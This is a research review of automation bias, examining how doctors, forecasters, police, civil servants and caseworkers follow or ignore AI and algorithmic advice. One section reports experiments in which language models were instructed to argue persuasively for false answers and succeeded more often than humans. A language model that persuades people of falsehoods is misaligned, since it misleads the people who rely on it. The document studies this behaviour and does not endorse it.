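The very experienced readers had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. They were hardly more accurate than inexperienced readers when the AI's suggestion was right, but more than twice as accurate when it was wrong. They were also much better at resisting suggestions that made a mammogram look more worrying than it was, averaging 1.2 on the study's measure of bias towards such suggestions, compared with 4.0 for inexperienced readers. Even so, they misclassified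 more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

These figures compare readers' accuracy when the suggestion was right with their accuracy when it was wrong. Part of the gap may therefore come from correct suggestions improving accuracy, and the figures do not show how much worse readers did with wrong advice than they would have done alone. The very experienced group also had only five people, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

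*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

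These results suggest that experience helps most with false alarms, because an expert can look at the marked spot and recognise a harmless feature. A missing mark is harder to correct, because the expert first has to notice that there is something to examine. The readers in the eye-tracking experiment worked in the British breast-screening service, but they still overlooked many of the cancers that the AI had missed.

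### Flawed advice from language models

Most of these tools gave an alert, a mark or a category, whereas a language model can also give reasons. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in how to use AI, worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. One group received the model's ordinary suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. The physicians could choose whether to consult the model. Those given the flawed suggestions reasoned less accurately despite their training. The trial had no untrained group, however, so it can't show whether the training reduced the harm.

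The clearest evidence that conversation makes wrong advice more persuasive comes from Jones and colleagues, though their participants were psychology students and online workers, not professionals. In one experiment, 420 students received advice either in a conversation of up to five minutes or as a single line stating the supposedly correct answer. On the last question, the advice was always wrong, and the students had been about 95% confident in their own correct answer. Of the students who had the conversation, 42% changed their answer, compared with 17% of those who received the single line.

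Fluent text may also hide some of the signs that an adviser is wrong. People often struggle to defend a claim they believe is false, and listeners can notice, but a language model can argue confidently for either side. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues assigned human advisers and language models to argue for either a true or a false answer. The humans succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, while the language models succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The models' success rate therefore fell by 15 percentage points, compared with 32 for the humans, although the difference between these drops could be due to chance. The models' messages were also about four times as long.

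These experiments probably exaggerate the risk from an ordinary office tool, because the researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to give false information. The experiments used GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which are well behind the leading models of late 2026. A newer model should make fewer mistakes, but it may argue for them more persuasively.

Professionals may also follow wrong advice because it is hard to check. Sánchez suggests that a doctor can easily check a mark on an image by looking at the marked area, whereas checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but the same difference would arise in a planning office. An officer can quickly measure a distance that the tool has flagged, but to check a page of drafted reasons for refusal, the officer has to reread the drawings and policies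 and consider what the draft left out.

### Does knowing more about AI help?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how people's background in AI affects their use of advice in a national security task. They surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, not military staff or officials. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then usually received advice, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

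Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to trust it most, because they would know enough to be impressed without seeing its limits. The results followed this pattern. People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most.

However, these figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance, not over-reliance. Many participants had good reason to take advice, since the average score in the practice rounds was only 2.65 out of five, and guessing would give 2.5. Among people who did poorly in practice, the share of changes that improved the answer rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at choosing when to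 follow it, though they may also have differed in other ways, such as education.

The index of background in AI is also a weak measure of real expertise. It gave most weight to familiarity with AI and experience of using it, and only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for the personnel who identify aircraft because those personnel are relatively junior. But trained personnel would have had much more than five practice rounds, and people with more skill at the task were generally less likely to change their answers.

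### How much harm do rare errors do?

Critics often object that the researchers in these experiments planted far more errors than a good tool would make. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the test mammograms and half of the physicians' written cases. If Dratsch and colleagues' inexperienced readers behaved the same way with a tool that was wrong only 1% of the time, their overall accuracy would be about 79%, compared with 62% at the experiment's error rate.

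Skitka's experiment makes it possible to estimate when a tool does more harm than good, because it included people without the aid. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, students with it were right 94.4% of the time and students without it 81.6%, a gain of 12.7 percentage points. On the 12 events that the aid got wrong or missed, students with it were right 47.0% of the time and students without it 98.6%, a loss of 51.6 points. If e is the share of events on which the aid fails, the net effect per 100 events is:

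net gain = 12.7 × (1 − e) − 51.6 × e

| Aid's error rate | Gained from correct advice | Lost to wrong or missing advice | Net effect per 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6 | 0.5 | +12.1 |
| 5% | 12.1 | 2.6 | +9.5 |
| 12% (as in the experiment) | 11.2 | 6.2 | +5.0 |
| 30% | 8.9 | 15.5 | −6.6 |

The aid would stop being useful at an error rate of about 20%, though the exact figure is uncertain. The aid's failures happened to occur on events that students found easy without it, and failures on harder events would have done less harm. On the other hand, people may check less as errors become rarer. But even if users caught no errors, a tool that failed 1% of the time would lose them only about one correct response per 100 events, leaving a large net gain.

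The average can hide serious harm because some errors matter much more than others. Suppose a council uses a tool on 2,000 applications a year and the tool is wrong on 1% of them. If officers followed wrong recommendations as often as Skitka's students did, the council would make 13 bad decisions a year on the tool's advice. That may be acceptable if the decisions concern the size of porches and the tool prevents 200 other mistakes, but much less so if several involve flood risk or if most affect the same group of residents.

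A Swedish trial shows that AI can improve results at the error rates that occur in practice. About 106,000 women were randomly assigned to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and that both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. These results include the effect of any automation bias among the radiologists, so that bias did not outweigh the benefit.

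Some tools in use make many errors, however. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Individual doctors were unlikely to discover this because they saw the alerts one patient at a time. An office therefore can't assume that its tool's errors are rare until someone has measured how often they occur.

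### Do people lose skill after long use?

The calculation above compares people with a tool to people who have never had it. Long use could also make people worse at the task when they work without the tool. In a 2025 study that Sánchez reviews, Budzyń and colleagues looked for this effect at four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with 648 done without AI in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced.

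The share of unaided colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points was 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the drop is unlikely to be pure chance. It remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

Sánchez calls this an early signal because the study did not randomly assign doctors or patients. Detection could have changed with the season or for other reasons unrelated to AI. The patients may also have differed. For example, if doctors used AI mainly for higher-risk patients once it was available, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas. Sánchez found no other direct evidence on skill loss among doctors.

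The benefit of AI when it is on could still be larger than the loss when it is off. In two randomised trials, AI raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found an adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. A clinic with those gains and the 6-point loss seen in Poland would find adenomas in a larger share of colonoscopies than before it introduced AI, as long as it used AI in more than about 30% to 40% of them. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different doctors and patients.

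The Polish study also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were just paying less attention. A doctor used to the AI's highlights may search less carefully on days without them, and may recover quickly after a reminder. To tell these apart, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, test everyone without it, then retest them after several months of unaided work.

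## How does reliance differ between kinds of expert work?

Nearly all the airline pilots in one simulator study acted on a false fire warning, while the national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiment gave little weight to advice from anyone. Training may make pilots more trusting, but the two jobs also differ. An engine is either on fire or not, and a pilot who ignores a real fire could lose the aircraft. An analyst forecasting sanctions has more time to think, may have information that the adviser lacks, and will rarely face such serious consequences for a wrong forecast.

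Several features of the work should affect how far people rely on an AI tool and whether they are right to. If a task has a correct answer, such as whether a scan shows a blood clot, someone can count the tool's errors and tell staff how often to expect them. This is harder for questions that are often open to argument, such as whether a building extension spoils a street. The sooner the correct answer is known, the sooner people can learn how good the advice is. Experts who have information the tool lacks have a good reason to override it when that information matters. The more the tool outperforms the expert, the more an override is likely to worsen the decision.

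Fear of being blamed for mistakes also affects reliance, but it can lead people either to avoid a tool or to follow it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla suggest in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that managers who answer to someone else may expect that person to value an algorithm's objectivity.

These features tend to occur together. Demand forecasters, for example, soon see how accurate their forecasts were but often work with simple tools, so comparing them with doctors can't show which feature explains a difference in reliance. Experiments that vary only the task get closer to an answer.

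### Tasks that seem objective or subjective

In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) found that people trusted and relied on algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective than for those that seemed objective. In their research summary, *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), they explain that consumers often expect algorithms to do worse at tasks people approach with intuition or emotion.

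A few words can change how objective a task seems. Castelo and colleagues ran two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm. One just mentioned the algorithm, while the other added that objective, quantifiable data was the best way to choose whom to date. People were more likely to click on the second, according to Boston University's summary of the research. The researchers also increased the use of algorithms for subjective tasks by making the algorithms seem more human in their understanding of emotion. The research included more than 1,400 participants in four online laboratory studies and more than 56,000 in two online field studies.

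These experiments mostly sampled consumers, who were choosing for themselves and had no professional duty to others. Clicks also measure interest in a service, which is closer to adoption than to reliance. The wording attracted people without improving the dating advice. A supplier of planning software could similarly present a judgement about a street's character as a score out of 100, and officers might defer to it more readily even though the judgement was no sounder.

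The preference for human judgement on subjective matters doesn't appear in every experiment. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked online participants to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions, and varied what they learned about whether a human or an algorithm had produced each answer. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers. This result and the preference found in other experiments could both hold, because judging a finished answer is different from choosing an adviser.

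### Radiologists and their tools

Radiologists are a better test than consumers, because they are experts and other people can often check their answers. In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, 227 radiologists estimated from chest X-rays how likely various conditions were, sometimes with an AI system's predictions and sometimes without. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) describe this as automation neglect in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*. The predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, but seeing the patient's clinical history did. The radiologists also tended to treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray. The same shadow could mislead both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent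 opinions.

Radiologists may behave differently when they use a tool every day on real patients. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tracked 389 radiologists in a large American health system as they read 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs. The health system introduced an AI tool at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The tool was an image classifier, much narrower than a modern language model. It moved scans with a suspected clot to the top of the queue and highlighted the suspicious area. Radiologists agreed with 97% of its negative results but only 84% of its positive ones.

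This gap may reflect distrust of the AI's warnings, but it could also arise because the tool's positive results are less reliable than its negative ones. In published tests, tools of this kind found 88% of clots and correctly cleared 86% of scans without one. Suppose 150 of every 1,000 patients scanned have a clot. A tool with that accuracy would flag 251 scans, only 132 of them correctly, while about 98% of its negative results would be correct. Radiologists should then accept far more of the negative results than of the positive ones, and agreeing with 84% of the flags would be too trusting. If the health system's tool was much more accurate, 84% might be about right.

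Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year after its introduction but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that these results were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them as carefully. Either explanation is possible, because the data compare the AI's results with the radiologists' final diagnoses, not with their first impressions. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same, but they would not reveal a modest change in errors.

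Individual radiologists also differed widely in how often they agreed with the tool's positive results, with no clear relationship to experience. Some rejected half of these results, while others accepted nearly all of them. Agreement was 91% among radiologists who hovered the cursor over about a quarter of the alerts, but 81% both among those who hovered over only 8% and among those who hovered over 45%. These last two groups would look identical in an override log, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the least engaged radiologists were bypassing the tool, while the most engaged were examining its findings closely.

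Departments can also respond differently to a tool that gives no reasons. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) examines three departments of a major American hospital where radiologists used AI to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. The AI's results often differed from the radiologists' first judgement without explanation, which left them less certain. In one department, radiologists regularly compared the AI's findings with their own knowledge and consistently took those findings into account in their final judgement. Radiologists in the other two departments did neither. The departments used different tools and assessed different conditions, so the contrast doesn't prove that questioning the AI made the difference. But it suggests that an unexplained disagreement is useful mainly to people with the time and a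 method to investigate it.

### When the tool is well ahead of the expert

Results from 2026 suggest that ignoring AI advice is becoming more harmful in medicine. One comes from the Swedish mammography trial, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in full in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The AI sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rate of cancers found between screenings as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without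 it, a difference that could be due to chance.

The other result comes from a diagnostic study that Microsoft announced in October 2026 in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Microsoft's system directs several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Park (2026) reports in the Korean news site iNews24 that the system was right in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General doctors were right in 36% of cases when they could use textbooks and the internet, and in 22% when they couldn't. On emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

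Neither study measures reliance directly. The Swedish researchers compared two ways of running a screening programme. The sorting, the help with detection or both may explain the extra cancers found, and the totals don't include how often a radiologist dismissed a correct warning. In Microsoft's study, the doctors and the AI worked separately, so no doctor had to decide whether to believe it.

The size of Microsoft's gap still matters for reliance because it determines how much a doctor loses by rejecting good advice. In 100 of the hard cases, a doctor who used reference materials but ignored the system would make 47 fewer correct diagnoses than one who followed it. If the doctor and the system make errors independently, the system alone is right in nearly nine cases for every one in which the doctor alone is right. If the same cases tend to be hard for both, the ratio is higher. In the earlier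 example of 100 planning applications, the AI was right only twice as often as the officer when they disagreed. A doctor would therefore need much stronger evidence to override Microsoft's system than the officer needed to override the AI.

The gap would probably be narrower in a hospital. Park notes that specialists or teams normally handle such difficult cases, whereas Microsoft compared its system with generalists. The study was also a simulation and did not establish patient outcomes (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which could also record how often doctors accept the system's advice.

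### What forecasters' adjustments are worth

Demand forecasters should be well placed to rely on a tool sensibly, because they learn within weeks or months what customers bought and often hear about promotions or price changes that are missing from the software's data. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) draws on more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Software made a first forecast from past sales using simple statistical methods, and staff could then adjust it. Their adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the companies. But small adjustments often made forecasts worse, and upward ones were much less likely to help than downward ones.

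*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier paper on the same companies, compared average errors, as a percentage of actual sales, before and after adjustment.

| Adjustment | Forecasts | Software's error | Error after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% |
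| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% |

Overall, staff adjustments at the three manufacturers cut the average forecast error by 3.6 percentage points. If staff had made only the downward adjustments, the average error across the same forecasts would have fallen by about 9 points.

Part of the contrast between upward and downward adjustments comes from how the researchers measured error. A forecast that is too low can miss by at most 100% of actual sales, but one that is too high can miss by any amount, so a few badly wrong upward adjustments can greatly raise the average error. The manufacturers' median error fell slightly after upward adjustments, from 20.2% to 17.6%. Still, staff were too optimistic. About 34% of the manufacturers' upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, compared with 28% of downward adjustments, and two-thirds of the forecasts they raised ended up too high.

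Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, think larger adjustments did better because they take nerve. Senior managers may question a big change that goes badly wrong, so forecasters tend to make one only when they have reliable information. Many small changes seemed to be made mainly to show that the forecaster was still doing the job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings adjusted more of the forecasts early in the agenda and accepted the later ones with little scrutiny. If Fildes and Goodwin are right, having to answer for overrides improved them by discouraging people from making them without a good reason.

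The retailer's upward adjustments doubled the average error, but Fildes and Goodwin found that its forecasters were often trying to avoid running out of stock rather than predict the most likely demand. They might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550, for example, to cover all but the most extreme demand. Some of the adjusted figures may have been sensible stock levels despite being poor predictions, although nobody at the company had worked out how much spare stock was worth paying for.

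Later evidence is less encouraging about the value of forecasters' inside knowledge. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. The researchers found little evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Instead, forecasters seemed to respond to irrelevant or less informative cues. As with the experts in Grove and Meehl's studies, extra information did not guarantee better judgement.

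A field experiment in retail shows more precisely when experts improve on software's recommendations. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) studied a car parts seller whose software recommended which products to remove from its stores. Merchants could overrule the software and keep a product. For each of about 4,400 products, the company followed the software in a random 15% of stores and the merchant in the rest. The researchers could therefore compare the profit from both decisions on the same product, which isn't possible with an ordinary override log.

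The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But merchants did better than the software on products whose sales were still growing, and worse on mature and declining ones. This is probably because newer products have little sales history for the software to use, so a merchant's knowledge of the market is more useful. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests that merchants could choose which products to stock and let the algorithm distribute them among stores.

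Quick results help only if people see them in a form they can understand. At the fashion retailer Zara, managers could override the sale prices a tool recommended. After the company gave them clearer feedback on the revenue they had earned, those who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more, according to IESE Business School.

### Where planning differs

Some of a planning officer's work resembles a radiologist's. A tool that measures the distance from an extension to a neighbour's window gives a right or wrong answer, and the officer can check it in a minute. Recommending approval or refusal is different because the officer has to weigh things that people value differently, such as one family's need for space and another's daylight. Councillors may change that balance after an election. Sales figures helped to show that the retailer's forecasters and the researchers had different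 goals, but officers and the designers of a planning tool could have different goals for years without anyone noticing.

Training a tool on past decisions would not solve this problem. The tool would predict what the council usually decides, so an officer who agreed with it would be consistent with earlier decisions, whether those were good or bad. An officer who disagreed with it could be making a mistake or correcting one the council had made before.

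Feedback in planning is also slower and patchier than in forecasting or medicine. Appeals test only refusals, and a local plan shapes a town for decades without anyone seeing what a different plan would have produced. Bail decisions present a related difficulty, since nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, but researchers can at least count what released defendants do. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used these outcomes in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* to estimate that most of the judges they studied were no better than chance at choosing which recommendations to override. Planning has no comparable outcome that everyone would accept as the measure of a good decision.

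The table below compares planning with the other fields. Its last column partly reflects how researchers looked for errors, since in some of the mammography experiments they deliberately included wrong advice.

| Work | Agreed correct answer? | When people learn it | What the expert may know that the tool doesn't | Tool's accuracy | Who answers for errors | Error most often observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
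| Medicine | Usually | Days to years, and only for some patients | Clinical history, the patient's condition | Good on many scans; well ahead of generalists on simulated hard cases | The doctor and the hospital | Giving good advice too little weight; following planted errors |
| Demand forecasting | Yes, if the company defines its goal | Weeks or months | Promotions, price changes, new products | Modest in the older studies | The forecaster and managers | Too many small or optimistic adjustments |
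| Bail decisions | Partly | Months, and only for released defendants | Details from the hearing | Better than most judges' overrides | The judge | Harmful overrides |
| Child protection | Partly | Months or years, often incompletely | The caller's account, family circumstances | Varies between tools and places | The caseworker and the agency | No single pattern |
| Planning | Yes for measurements; often not for the decision | Months for refusals that go to appeal; rarely for approvals | The site, local circumstances | Rarely measured on local cases | The officer and the council | Little use of earlier tools; few measurements of reliance on AI |

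## Do public officials follow algorithmic advice selectively?

A car parts seller can use profit to judge whether its merchants were right to overrule the software, but most public offices have no comparable measure. The law may also require an official to consider each case on its merits and give reasons. The people affected usually can't switch to another provider, and a serious mistake can lead to a lawsuit or press coverage. These conditions could make officials more careful with an algorithm's advice, or lead them to use it to shield themselves from blame.

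The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. He argued that general rules rarely fit every case, so these workers have wide discretion and in effect make policy through their individual decisions. That discretion lets an official correct a tool's mistakes, but it also allows selective adherence.

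### Choosing which teacher to let go

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants imagined that they sat on a high school's board and had to choose which of three teachers' contracts to end after a trial year. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The researchers told some participants that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

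The scores always conflicted with the written evaluations. One teacher scored 4, another 6 and another 8, but the teacher who scored 4 never had the worst written evaluation and sometimes had the best. Participants who let that teacher go were following the score despite evidence against it.

The first experiment, in February 2020, had 605 participants from the general public. They are plausible decision-makers because Dutch school boards can include parents and other volunteers. Of those who thought the score came from an algorithm, 11.5% followed it, compared with 11.9% of those who thought it came from consultants. In a second experiment with 904 people, the figures were similar, at 10.8% and 9.5% respectively. About four in five participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

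Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias, which they defined as following an algorithm more than an equivalent human expert. The usual definition doesn't require a comparison with human advice, and by that definition up to one participant in nine may have shown the bias. We can't tell from the experiments whether they did, because the task had no correct answer. If the scores really were 95% accurate, many of the people who rejected them may have made the worse choice.

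To test for selective adherence, the second experiment varied the surname of the teacher with the lowest score. Half the participants saw a typical Dutch surname, and the other half saw El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, a group that often faces negative stereotypes. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the low score when the teacher had the Moroccan surname and 8.6% when the teacher had a Dutch one. If the surname had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time in the predicted direction and about 8% of the time in either direction.

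The table shows these results by the supposed source of the score. It also includes the third experiment, which repeated the task with civil servants.

| Participants | Source of the score | Followed it, Dutch surname | Followed it, Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, March 2020 | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Public, March 2020 | Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, February 2021 | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
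| Civil servants, February 2021 | Consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Among the public, nearly all of the gap came from people who thought they were reading consultants' scores. Among those who thought the scores came from an algorithm, the surname made a difference of only one percentage point. This contrast could be due to chance, so it does not show that algorithms reduce prejudice. But the experiment provides little direct evidence that people follow algorithms selectively.

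The design also can't separate selective adherence from ordinary discrimination. The Moroccan surname always went with the lowest score, so some participants might have let that teacher go regardless of the score. A clearer test would also give the surname to teachers with high scores. If participants followed the low scores more and the high scores less, they would be using the advice selectively.

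### Did a scandal change civil servants' answers?

The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment worked for ministries, municipalities, the police and other public bodies. They followed the algorithm's score less often than the consultants' score (4.8% compared with 8.6%). They were also less likely to follow a low score for a teacher with a Moroccan surname than for one with a Dutch surname, the reverse of the pattern among the public.

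Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute both results mainly to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used a learning algorithm to flag high-risk benefit applicants, and nationality was one of its criteria. Staff then checked the flagged applications by hand. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud and ordered some to repay tens of thousands of euros. Many of the accused families were of Moroccan, Turkish or Dutch Antillean origin. The Dutch data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, less than three weeks before the survey began.

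The scandal is a good explanation for the civil servants' caution about the algorithm. They followed the consultants about as often as the public had, so they had not become wary of all advice. A third of them mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the researchers did not randomly assign this knowledge, so those who had it may have differed in other ways.

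The surname result is harder to explain. Civil servants may have become more alert to discrimination after the scandal, or they may have wanted to look fair in a survey run by a panel with government links. Either would produce the same answers for algorithms and consultants, which is roughly what the experiment found. Professional training could also make officials less prejudiced than the public, though Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt this because other research has found discrimination among trained officials. The third experiment changed both the participants and the date, and the researchers had no results from civil servants before the scandal, so they can't tell which change mattered.

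### Police officers and advice that matches their own view

Officials may also favour advice that fits their professional judgement, whether or not a stereotype is involved. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, tested this with 124 Dutch police officers in 2021. The officers read up to three short scenarios about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, they chose between two places to cut off the suspects' escape. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the places.

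Interviews with other officers had shown which place most of them would choose. For example, they said cash machine robbers nearly always escape in fast cars by motorway, so a place near the motorway matched their judgement. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI recommended the expected place and whether it gave a reason. Officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

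| Recommendation | Trust without a reason | Trust with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicted with officers' usual judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Matched officers' usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Matching advice raised trust by about 0.4 points on average. Giving a reason had no statistically significant effect. A later study of predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), found that explanations combining text and visuals increased retired police officers' stated trust but did not improve their decisions.

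Selten and colleagues concluded that officers trust and follow AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought. The trust ratings support a weaker claim, since officers rated even conflicting advice above the midpoint of 4. The evidence on compliance is indirect because the main analysis did not compare how often officers followed matching and conflicting advice. It found that each extra point of trust went with about 28% higher odds of following the AI. For an officer who would otherwise follow it 60% of the time, a 0.4-point increase in trust would correspond to a rate of only about 62%.

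A comparison with officers who received no advice would show more clearly whether the AI changed anyone's mind. The experiment included such a group, but the researchers left it out of the analysis because it did not fit their hypotheses.

### Why confirming advice adds little accuracy

People can reasonably trust advice more when it matches their own view. In the earlier example of 100 planning applications, the AI was right in 86% of the cases where it agreed with the officer and 67% of the cases where it disagreed.

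It is a mistake to follow AI advice only when it agrees with one's own judgment, because the advice then never changes a decision. An officer who gets 70 cases right alone would still get 70 right with the advice, even if the AI were replaced with one that was right in 95. The officer would also feel surer about the cases in which both were wrong. With numerical forecasts, people who accept only advice close to their own estimate can make small corrections, but they will miss the large errors, for which advice is most useful.

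Selten and colleagues point out that an official will probably not correct a tool's error if it matches the official's own prejudice. They add that a fairer tool may not help either, because an official who holds that prejudice will tend to reject its advice.

Selective adherence can also produce unequal results even when a tool is equally accurate for everyone. Suppose a planning tool gives 100 warnings about applications from each of two estates, and 60 of each set are right. Officers refuse 80% of the flagged applications from the first estate and 40% from the second, whether or not the warnings are right. They would wrongly refuse 32 applications from the first estate and 16 from the second, and dismiss 12 valid warnings about the first and 36 about the second.

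### How caseworkers respond to predictions and chatbots

Officials making real decisions can respond to a prediction in ways its designers did not intend. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, analysed a field experiment that a Swiss employment service ran in 2013 and 2014 with 86 caseworkers and 3,183 job seekers. Caseworkers and a simple statistical model each predicted how long each person would be out of work, and the caseworkers saw the model's prediction for a random half of their cases. The service hoped this would lead caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment.

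The predictions led caseworkers to spend more effort on people who were already likely to find work quickly. When the model predicted no more than 90 days of unemployment, caseworkers who saw the prediction were more likely to hold a second meeting within a month. The effect was largest when the caseworker also expected a short period of unemployment. These job seekers left unemployment sooner, and their later wages were no different.

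Without the model's prediction, caseworkers did not hold more early meetings with people they expected to find work quickly, so they were not simply favouring easy cases. Arni and Körtner suggest that the caseworkers feared blame. If the model predicts two months of unemployment and the person is still out of work after six, a supervisor may conclude that the caseworker did too little. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly because it did not vary what supervisors could see.

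The caseworkers had little reason to believe the model, which explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while their own estimates explained 3.3%. Where the researchers had follow-up estimates, the prediction had changed caseworkers' expectations only modestly. A poor prediction can therefore affect how officials treat people even if it barely changes their expectations.

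*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested advice from generative AI. The 125 participants helped people apply for public benefits, but worked for nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles rather than the government. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance rules without looking anything up. Some received no help, while others saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance to control what share were correct, from 53% to 100%.

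Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions got 49% of the questions right. Those with the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, got 57%. Those with the most accurate chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, got 76%. They would have scored about 20 percentage points higher by copying every suggestion.

Wrong suggestions also lowered accuracy. On 35 questions for which some participants saw a wrong suggestion, accuracy was 38% without help, 73% with a right suggestion and 18.5% with a wrong one. The drop was about two-thirds on easy questions, but only four of the 35 were easy.

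Caseworkers could hardly tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. Their ratings of a chatbot's accuracy had a correlation of 0.04 with its real accuracy, and they did not agree with more accurate chatbots significantly more often. Whether they followed a suggestion seemed to depend more on their general willingness to agree than on the suggestion's quality. More than a third also failed a demanding attention check, and their inattention may resemble how busy people read advice at work.

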